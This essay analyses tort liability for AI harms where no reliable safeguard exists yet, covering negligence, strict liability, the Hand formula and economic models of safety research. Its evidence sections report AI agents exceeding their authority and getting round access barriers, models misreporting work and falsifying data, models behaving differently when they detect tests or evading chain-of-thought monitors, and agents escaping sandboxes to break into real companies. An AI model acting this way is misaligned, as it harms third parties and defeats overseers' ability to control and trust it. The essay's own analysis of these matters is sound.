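# Liability for AI harms when no effective safeguard is yet known

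## How liability is meant to produce safety, and what it assumes

Liability for AI harms is the legal responsibility of those who develop, supply or use AI systems to pay for the damage the systems cause. In the United States and other common-law countries, most of it arises under tort law, a body of largely judge-made rules that allow an injured person to sue for compensation. Tort law is also meant to prevent accidents, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to spend money on avoiding them. Economists and many legal scholars care about this purpose at least as much as they do about compensation.

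The argument assumes there is something useful to spend the money on. That is usually true for brakes and guard rails, but nobody yet has a reliable safeguard against some kinds of AI misbehaviour, so useful spending would have to go into research, with no guarantee of a result. Whether the threat of damages can get such research funded depends first on how the threat works in ordinary cases.

### How the prospect of damages changes behaviour

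Suppose a developer faces a one-in-ten chance each year of a $20 million judgment, an expected cost of $2 million a year. A testing programme that halved the chance would save an expected $1 million a year, so a company that watches its costs will buy the programme if it costs less than that. No official has to know that the programme exists. This matters for AI because regulators will probably know much less about the technology than the companies they supervise, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out.

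Liability leads a company to take enough care only if the damages it expects to pay match the harm it expects to cause, and often they will not. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and so never sue. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and a company that cannot pay in full (lawyers call it judgment-proof) has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond what it could pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that some firms will avoid investigating or documenting dangers, because the records could later help a plaintiff. These researchers would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

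### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that condition, so a company that took reasonable care still pays in full for the harm it causes.

Residual harm is the expected harm that remains after every justified known precaution has been taken. Under negligence, the victims bear it. Shavell (2024), an economist of accident law, concludes that negligence does not properly control how much people engage in dangerous activities, since careful injurers do not pay for the residual harm. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, illustrates this with driving and dog ownership. A court will ask whether a driver was careless, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a poodle would have done as well as a rottweiler,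 and it would struggle to answer those questions if it did ask. Strict liability leaves them to the driver and the dog owner, who know what the trip and the dog are worth to them.

Strict liability also has drawbacks. Victims' behavior affects accidents too, and Weil acknowledges the argument of William Landes and Richard Posner, two leading defenders of negligence, that strict liability encourages victims to do too much of whatever exposes them to harm. It may also discourage useful inventions, because a developer would pay for the harm its system does but receive only part of the benefit.

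American courts apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add more. Even for these activities, the defendant is not strictly liable for every injury. If a bomb rolls onto someone's foot without exploding, for example, a court will ask whether the injury came from the danger that justified strict liability.

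### Defective products

Product liability is a separate branch of tort law for people whom a defective product injures. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, divides defects into three categories:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, as when one bottle in a batch leaves the factory with a crack. In the definition that Open Casebook reproduces, the defect counts "even though all possible care was exercised".
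- A design defect lies in the intended design itself, so every unit has it.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

Product liability is only partly strict, though lawyers often call it strict. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) told its clients when the *Restatement* appeared that only manufacturing defects lead to strict liability, while claims about design and warnings depend on reasonableness. The mix varies by state.

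Copies of a trained AI model are ordinarily identical, so a dangerous tendency that emerged in training is present in all of them. That is hard to describe as a manufacturing defect, meaning a fault in one unit from a sound production line. A plaintiff will probably have to argue about design or warnings instead, and the developer's reasonableness is relevant to those claims. The plaintiff may first have to show that software is a product at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on this in 2024, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical object.

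### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to what reasonable care requires comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a line of barges broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted their moorings. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had left twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose.

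Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless in leaving it unattended. He reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner has a duty to take precautions when B < PL. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and crews were moving barges in haste during the short January days. He declined to say whether the same applied at night.

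As an invented example, suppose an attendant costs $30 a day and a sinking would cost $50,000. The attendant reduces the chance of a sinking on any day from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, which reduces expected losses from $50 a day to $10. He saves $40 a day and costs $30, so leaving him ashore is negligent. If he cost $45 a day, leaving him ashore would not be negligent, even though $45 is less than the $50 expected loss without him. Weil explains that the relevant P is the reduction in probability that the precaution brings, because most precautions leave some danger.

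In the example, they leave a loss of $10 a day. Nobody is negligent for that loss, so under a negligence rule it falls on whoever the barge hits.

The calculation needs figures for B, L and the reduction in P. In an earlier case, from 1940, Hand himself warned that these factors are practically impossible to quantify. The difficulty is worse where technology is changing. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by the economist Mario Rizzo, gives his view that courts in a changing world lack the information for such fine tuning. Rizzo saw this as a reason to prefer strict liability, under which a court need not judge whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable.

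It is also unclear which precautions a court should consider when it applies the formula. Anderson, in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection in the Economic Analysis*, asks why Hand considered only the cost of an attendant and not the cost of designing barges that do not leak after a collision. A court that treats the design of barges as fixed gives people good reason to look after the barges they have but no reason to build better ones. A court that treats everything as open to change may encourage better barges, but it also gives someone who can see that another party has already been careless less reason to step in. Anderson concludes that no general theory can settle the choice, which depends on the facts of each kind of accident. A court would face a version of the same problem in deciding whether safety research counts as a precaution at all.

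### The least-cost avoider

Another approach places liability on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply. This idea owes most to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who defined the least-cost avoider in 1970 with a thought experiment. If the costs of an accident fell on someone at random, the least-cost avoider would be the party whom that person would find it most worthwhile to bribe into behaving differently.

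Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of their *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, show what can go wrong when the law does not place liability on the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply. Suppose an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. If careless victims cannot recover damages, the injurer may skip the $5 measure, expecting the victim either to spend the $50 or to lose the lawsuit. If the victim spends the $50, preventing the accident has cost $45 more than necessary.

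They also reverse the Hand formula, so that the injurer pays unless the victim, but not the injurer, could have avoided the accident for less than it cost. With perfect foresight, this rule would prevent as many accidents as the ordinary one. The only change would be that injurers, rather than victims, pay for accidents not worth preventing. The practical case for any rule therefore depends on who actually knows what, and on who can use that knowledge.

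Calabresi and Hirschoff therefore propose that a court decide which party was in the better position to compare the costs of the accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party should bear the loss, and the court should not try to work out for itself whether a precaution was worth its cost. They think this judgment is usually easier to get right, though not simple, because the party best able to weigh the costs and the party best able to act may be different. The court then has to compare their advantages.

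One of their examples comes very close to the problem of missing safeguards. A product causes a tiny fraction of its users to lose a leg, and a warning does little for users who cannot tell whether they are in danger. The manufacturer does not know who is vulnerable either, but over time it can develop a different product or a test that identifies the people at risk. If the product is the only medicine that will save a patient's life, even a perfect warning gives the patient no useful way to act, but the manufacturer can still weigh the occasional lost leg against the cost of research into a safer substitute. On this view, a party can be the right one to hold liable before any remedy exists, because it is best placed to decide whether to look for one.

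Calabresi and Hirschoff recognized that making drug companies pay for such injuries could leave too few companies or too few drugs. They thought a public subsidy would solve this problem far better than removing the liability.

The approach has its own information problems. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows the other's costs, each may rely on the other and both may do too little. An AI system can easily have three such parties: the developer, a business that adapts the model, and the user. The developer seems by far the best placed to prevent defects that arise in training, but may not be the best placed to prevent a foolish choice of where to use the system.

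### Safeguards that exist, and safeguards that may not

How well any of this works depends on the state of the technology, and three situations call for separate treatment.

In the simplest case, the developer left out a known safeguard. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. If better containment was available, negligence law handles the case reasonably well, because a court can estimate what that containment would have cost and how much it would have reduced the danger.

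The problem is harder when no safeguard exists yet but somebody could probably find one at some cost. The Hand formula can cover this situation if a court treats research as a precaution. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a safeguard that prevents $50 million of expected harm. Its expected benefit is $15 million, so a reasonable developer would fund it. But the 30 per cent is a guess that few people outside the company could check. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask only whether the company used well-established techniques for alignment (making a system behave as its designers intend) and other established safety practices. Weil is an advocate who helped to design a strict liability bill in Rhode Island, but his prediction fits how courts treat drivers. If he is right, a developer can satisfy the negligence standard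 without looking for new safeguards.

In the last situation, nobody knows whether a safeguard can exist, so there is no B to put into the formula and no reduction in P. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. Under ordinary negligence rules, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, but there may be no such precaution.

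Even when no effective safeguard is known, a developer can take precautions by limiting, delaying or cancelling the release. The cost of these precautions is the value that the company and its customers lose, which a court could in principle put into Hand's formula. But Weil doubts that courts will ask whether building such a system was reasonable, given what anyone knew about making it safe. Strict liability would leave that question to the developer, which would have to weigh expected damages against expected revenue before releasing anything.

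Strict liability would also give the developer a stake in research. In the barge example, $10 a day of residual harm comes to $3,000 per barge over a year of 300 working days, or $3 million for a fleet of a thousand. An owner who has to pay that sum would have a reason to want an automatic pump that nobody has yet invented. An owner who is liable only for negligence would have much less reason. Economists have tested this intuition in formal models of research, where spillovers and limited funds complicate it.

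### Dangers nobody could know and dangers nobody can fix

An unknowable hazard is a danger that the science of the time could not have revealed, such as a drug side effect that no existing test would detect. It is easily confused with a known hazard without a known remedy, which is a danger everyone is aware of but nobody can yet reliably prevent. Much of the AI misbehaviour that worries researchers is of the second kind. For example, van der Merwe and colleagues describe a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. They note that neither the user nor the developer predicted the act, but that the developer could at least arguably have foreseen the possibility.

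The law applies different rules to unknowable and known hazards. With an unknowable hazard, the parties dispute whether the injury was foreseeable and whether a manufacturer had to warn of something it could not have discovered. In Europe they may also dispute whether the development-risk defence applies, which protects a producer when scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. A developer that has published warnings about its own systems will find these arguments hard to use. With a known hazard, the parties dispute what the developer could have done about it. In a design case, the claimant must often identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer one, and the developer's best reply may be that none existed. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, however, danger that persists despite reasonable care helps justify imposing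 liability.

Timing complicates both kinds of case, because a safeguard may appear after the injury but before the trial. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, *Four Tests for Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Klevorick, 1985) suggested that judging defendants using information that emerged later may encourage technological advances, though other scholars doubted this.

For a known hazard without a known remedy, then, we need evidence on two questions. The first is whether the developer or the people it happens to fall on should bear the residual harm. The second is whether making developers bear it produces safety research, or whether they spend the money on insurance and lawyers instead.

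## Evidence from AI testing: which safeguards work and which do not yet exist

Developers can already reduce most kinds of AI misbehaviour but have rarely eliminated one. A known safeguard may remove part of the danger while nobody yet knows how to remove the rest. The amount of remaining danger varies considerably between kinds of misbehaviour, as does the evidence that research is reducing it.

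OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers six kinds of failure: false statements, manipulation by hostile text, users getting round a model's refusals, agents exceeding their authority, deception, and models behaving differently when tested. OpenAI published it with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, and compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was testing its own product. It chose difficult cases and ran many of the tests without the extra safeguards the model has in ordinary use, so the failure rates are not estimates of what customers experience.

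### Refusals, hostile text and false statements

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a cyberattack. Developers train models to resist such prompts and add classifiers, separate programs that screen for harmful content. OpenAI tested Astra against automated attackers that could adjust their approach, and counted the model as safe only if it withstood every attempt. This standard is demanding because a model that resisted 99 per cent of independent attempts would still have about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, even though OpenAI had not used these attackers to train it.

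OpenAI found that Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. However, for users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk, Astra can refuse a wider range of requests that might serve good or bad ends. OpenAI calls Astra its most robust model but does not claim that jailbreaks no longer work.

Prompt injection is manipulation through hostile text in material that a model reads, such as a web page that tells a shopping agent to send money to a stranger. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that produces such text, while trying not to harm the models' legitimate work. With Astra, the failure rate in the company's own tests fell from 3.77 per cent to 0.21 per cent. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would still succeed at least once in 8.5 per cent of scenarios against Astra, compared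 with 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

How often a model makes false statements in normal use is harder to establish. OpenAI reran conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects error rates in this sample to be much higher than in normal use, because it selected conversations that had gone wrong. A developer could reduce errors further by having the model decline more questions, but this would make it less useful.

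For all three problems, a developer that left out the known safeguards would resemble the barge owner who left no attendant aboard, and an injured person could identify the missing safeguards. Failures that occur even with those safeguards are residual harm, at least with today's technology. But the fall from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent between two models suggests that more research would reduce that harm.

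### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something the user did not permit in order to finish a task. One simple safeguard is a written policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask for approval. OpenAI tested this in simulated office work that it had designed to invite mistakes. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, but Astra's only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. It reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions, but Astra's data-leak rate stayed above 4 per cent. The policy also makes an agent less convenient to use, since an agent that keeps asking for approval does less on its own.

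Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in other OpenAI tests. After meeting a barrier such as an access-denied message, Astra looked for a way round it in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, got less reassuring results when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A clear instruction is therefore an easy precaution that works most of the time.

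In the institute's tests, Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and Astra may have acted differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, the two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests.

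In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), offers an explanation for such uneven results. He writes that rewarding a model for good behaviour during training can be very effective in the average case, but that this depends on which situations the training covered and how the model generalises to new ones.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said anything to do with safety involves a trade-off.

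Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes that trade-off. The new model was better at finishing complex tasks, but OpenAI finds it difficult to encourage this persistence while keeping an agent within its limits. The company did not yet know the cause of the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intends to investigate and then train the same underlying model with rewards for the right behaviour.

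Shelving the model was itself a precaution. Someone could probably find a better technical safeguard, since researchers can measure the problem and have sometimes reduced it. But a developer cannot yet count on an improvement carrying over to its next model.

### Deception and awareness of being tested

An agent that exceeds its authority may also misreport what it did. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to produce false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told in the instructions what harm false data would do, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs.

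Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra is honest. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 50.6 per cent of samples, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Apollo also had only three days for its testing.

One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step. An automated monitor flagged seriously objectionable behaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, 34 times for Astra (0.063 per cent of tasks) and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases. Astra was still flagged less often when OpenAI excluded the cases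 in which either model showed such awareness, but this correction works only if a model states that awareness in its reasoning.

Developers therefore also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. It also reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This decline came even though OpenAI has made this kind of monitoring a core research goal.

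Pachocki hopes researchers can reverse it, but he writes that they have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Of the six problems, models behaving well only during tests comes closest to a problem where nobody knows whether a reliable safeguard can exist.

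### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in an environment isolated from the internet, with certain safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. They took control of part of its production system and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

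Better precautions were available. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents were communicating through an internal system in a way nobody intended. But the people who dealt with an outage of that system in early July did not know about this communication. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, Amazon engineer Eric Brandwine similarly blames infrastructure and controls more than models "going rogue".

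The models' behaviour was also a cause. Pachocki points out that the agents kept to one limit by not trying to trick people into giving them access, but went beyond their task in other ways that conflicted with their training. The agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw, so carelessness was not the only reason the isolation failed.

The omission was plainer at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where a "configuration error" had connected models under test to the internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models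 had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A model's belief that it is in a test can therefore contribute to real harm, as well as make test results harder to interpret.

A correct configuration would probably have prevented these break-ins at little cost. The three organisations would therefore have a plausible negligence claim without having to show how to build a model that keeps to its scope. Such a claim would give Anthropic a strong reason to check its configurations, but a weaker one to find out why the models carried on once they were connected. Isolation can substitute for a well-behaved model during testing, but it is much less useful to a customer whose agent needs the internet to do its job.

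### Whether money can buy a new safeguard

Astra's improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol are some evidence that safety research produces results. But Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely intertwined with general progress in AI, so these improvements do not show how much extra safety spending alone would achieve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this more directly by having AI agents do the research. Two of the three have Anthropic affiliations, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and claims that a source does not support. For each, five agents worked in parallel on a small, openly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model,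 trained it for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score, then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour and never saw the test questions.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the retraining achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that began at 60 out of 100 and reached 80 had closed half the gap to 100. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. A geometric mean is zero if any component is zero, so a method that left one test unimproved scored zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

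For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the leading method beat the original model on a further test the agents had not been working towards. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly luck.

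Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Neither figure includes the graphics processors or the work of building the tests. Even so, once someone has found a way to measure a kind of misbehaviour, looking for a safeguard may be very cheap. A developer would then find it hard to argue that the search was not worth the cost.

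The resulting safeguards were far from complete. One of the ten problems was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In tests where Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered, even the full version closed less than 30 per cent of the gap on this problem. They did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance, but no reported result came from these attempts.

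In one early trial on a commercial model, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and brought its score in a simulated behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The agents' result is striking given that they used about 2,400 training examples, but the unfinished version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems.

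### Rare failures and future ones

The method depends on having a test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are new in the most advanced models, while others seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Their agents could not work on either kind. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability. They suggest future research on training a system to predict new failures from a model's training and the history of earlier versions.

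Even a good test can miss a rare failure. Apollo found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs, but if the true rate were 1 in 6,700, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in that many independent runs. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 150 failures. The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that often recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by reviewing more than 141,000 runs, after the harm had happened.

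Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors, because much of the work is hard for either people or AI agents to check. Unlike a developer who knows that no solution has been found, one who paid for such research could release a system in the sincere belief that it was safe, and discover the mistake only after someone was hurt.

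## Economic models: which liability rules reward research into new safeguards

Economic models of accidents usually give the injurer a fixed list of precautions to choose from. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) uses an example with three levels of care. An accident would cost 100, and its probability with no care is 15 per cent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the expected loss to 10. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8. The cost of care plus the expected loss is therefore 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best for society even though high care would prevent more accidents.

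A strictly liable injurer pays for care and losses, so it chooses moderate care to minimize its total cost. Under negligence, a court that knew the figures would require moderate care, and the injurer would take it to avoid paying damages. Both rules produce the same care and differ only in who pays the remaining 10 in losses. That difference affects safety when someone could pay for research to add a fourth option to the list.

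### A worked example

Suppose a developer has installed every known safeguard in its AI system and still expects the system to cause $100 million of harm over the coming year, all of it to strangers. A $30 million research project would have a 50% chance of finding a new safeguard before the year begins. The safeguard would cost $5 million to install and would cut the expected harm to $20 million.

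If the project succeeds, society avoids $80 million of harm for $5 million, a benefit of $75 million. The expected gain from starting the project, in millions of dollars, is:

0.5 × (80 − 5) − 30 = 7.5

Research is worth its cost when p × (H − I) > R, where p is the chance that the research succeeds, H is the harm the safeguard would prevent, I is the cost of installing the safeguard, and R is the cost of the research.

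A strictly liable developer that does no research expects to pay $100 million in damages. If it funds the project, it pays $30 million at the start, then another $25 million for installation and damages if the research succeeds, or the full $100 million in damages if it fails. Its average total is $92.5 million, so research saves the developer $7.5 million, the same amount that society gains.

Under negligence, the same developer pays no damages because it has already taken every known precaution, so the $30 million spent on research would be a pure loss. Success would add to that loss, because a court would probably expect the developer to install a $5 million safeguard that prevents $80 million of harm. The developer's expected loss from the research is 30 + 0.5 × 5 = $32.5 million. The victims' expected harm falls by $40 million, but the developer receives none of that benefit.

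| Rule | Developer's cost without research ($m) | Expected cost with research ($m) | Developer's gain from research ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Negligence, new safeguard optional | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Negligence, new safeguard required once found | 0 | 32.5 | −32.5 |

The result for strict liability holds only if the developer can pay $100 million and rivals don't copy its discovery. The result for negligence holds only if the victims are third parties rather than customers. Customers who expected to suffer the harm themselves would pay up to $80 million more for the safer system, so the developer could recover its research costs through its prices without any liability. Weil accepts that customers exert some such pressure, though it weakens when harm is hard to detect or switching to a competitor is expensive. People whose identities are stolen by someone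 else's AI agent can't exert this pressure.

### Research that negligence does reward

A careful developer pays for its own precautions under both negligence and strict liability, so it gains from finding a cheaper way to take them. Suppose the known safeguards cost $100 million a year, perhaps because monitoring an agent's actions takes a lot of computing power. A $10 million project has a 50% chance of cutting that bill by $30 million without reducing the protection. The expected gain is 0.5 × $30 million − $10 million = $5 million under either rule.

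A negligence rule therefore affects which research a developer funds as well as how much. In these examples, the developer would fund the project that saves it $30 million and reject the one that saves other people $80 million.

Even the reward for cheaper safeguards depends on how the court defines reasonable care. If the court requires $100 million of spending on safety, a developer that finds a way to get the same protection for $70 million gains nothing, because it must still spend the other $30 million. If the court instead requires a certain level of safety, the developer saves that $30 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013), in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, recommend basing the standard mainly on the level of safety, so that whoever pays for an innovation also receives its benefits.

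Some inventions make precautions cheaper and accidents rarer. A better monitoring program, for example, might use less computing power and catch more bad behaviour. Under negligence, a developer might fund it for the savings alone, and strangers would also be safer. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* models this kind of invention with two firms, only one of which innovates. In the model, how negligence and strict liability compare depends on the type of innovation and on how the regulator behaves.

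*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a manufacturer that can invest in making autonomous cars safer. In the model, people may buy such a car partly to avoid the effort of driving carefully and partly to pass liability to the manufacturer. Holding both human drivers and manufacturers strictly liable then leads to more efficient research spending than a negligence rule does. A business that hands work to an AI agent is in a similar position to the car's buyer, although it may keep more control over the agent than a passenger has over a car.

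### Finding out how dangerous a system is

Before looking for a safeguard, a developer may need to find out how much harm its system could do. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) studies the decision whether to seek this information. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle 2014) presents and extends Shavell's results.

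The injurer in this kind of model does not know whether its activity is relatively safe or dangerous, but it knows the odds. It can find out before deciding how much care to take. The information is useful only before an accident, when the injurer can still take more care if the activity is dangerous or less if it is relatively safe.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the information, the care and the accidents, so it finds out whenever that is worthwhile for society. Under negligence, the result depends on what the court expects the injurer to have known. Bajtelsmit and Thistle distinguish four versions of the rule:

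- The court treats failure to find out as negligent in itself, however much care the injurer took.
- The court requires the care that would suit a fully informed injurer, even if getting the information was not worth the cost.
- The court requires that same care only if the information was worth getting.
- The court requires only the care that suits what the injurer actually knew.

The last version can reward a developer for not testing its system. Suppose a court would expect a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is to spend $10 million on care. If testing showed the system to be relatively safe, the court would expect $2 million, and if it showed the system to be dangerous, $28 million. If the two results are equally likely, the developer's expected spending after testing is $15 million, so not testing would save it $5 million on average, even if the test were free.

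Other versions can have the opposite result. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that negligence gives injurers too strong an incentive to seek information. An injurer that learns what care is due and takes it pays no damages, even for accidents that still happen, so information is worth more to the injurer than to society. In these models, negligence can produce too much investigation or too little, depending on how the court treats ignorance.

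Shavell's analysis assumes that injurers care only about average costs and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions. A company that insures before testing its product pays a premium based on the average danger. If it tests first, it risks a higher premium should the test reveal a danger, which economists call classification risk. A risk-averse company may then prefer not to test, even under strict liability. An insurer could solve this by charging every company the same premium and giving a rebate to those that discover a danger and take the extra care it calls for. This works only if the insurer can observe how much care each company takes.

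Bajtelsmit and Thistle also assume that courts make no mistakes and that information is perfect. Neither assumption fits AI very well, since an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The injurer in these economic models also already has precautions to choose from and needs only to learn how much to use them, but a developer that has discovered a danger may have no precautions available.

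### Developing the safeguard itself

*The development of care technology under liability law* (Endres and Bertram, 2006) deals with that later stage, in which the means of taking care can improve. *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram, 2008) continues this work with a model of companies that can develop better ways to control pollution. In the model, liability law leads companies to the best technology and the best level of pollution control only under very restrictive conditions. The exact match between private and social gain in the worked example is therefore a special case that depends on leaving out rivals and most other complications.

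*Strategic R&D Investment Under Liability Law*, by Endres and Friehe, adds competition by modelling two rival firms. Its results for strict liability follow a standard economic account of how rivals invest. The results for negligence are much less regular and depend on when the authorities set the standard of care, whether each firm has its own standard and whether precautions are durable.

In the worked example, the developer would lose $30 million by funding the project if a legislature fixed the standard permanently before the research began, and $32.5 million if the standard rose after a success. A separate standard for each firm would discourage research further, because only the developer that made the discovery would have to spend the extra $5 million. Its rival would also bear that cost under a common standard. The developer might even gain from this if its rival found the safeguard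 harder to install, but that gain would have little to do with how many injuries the safeguard prevented.

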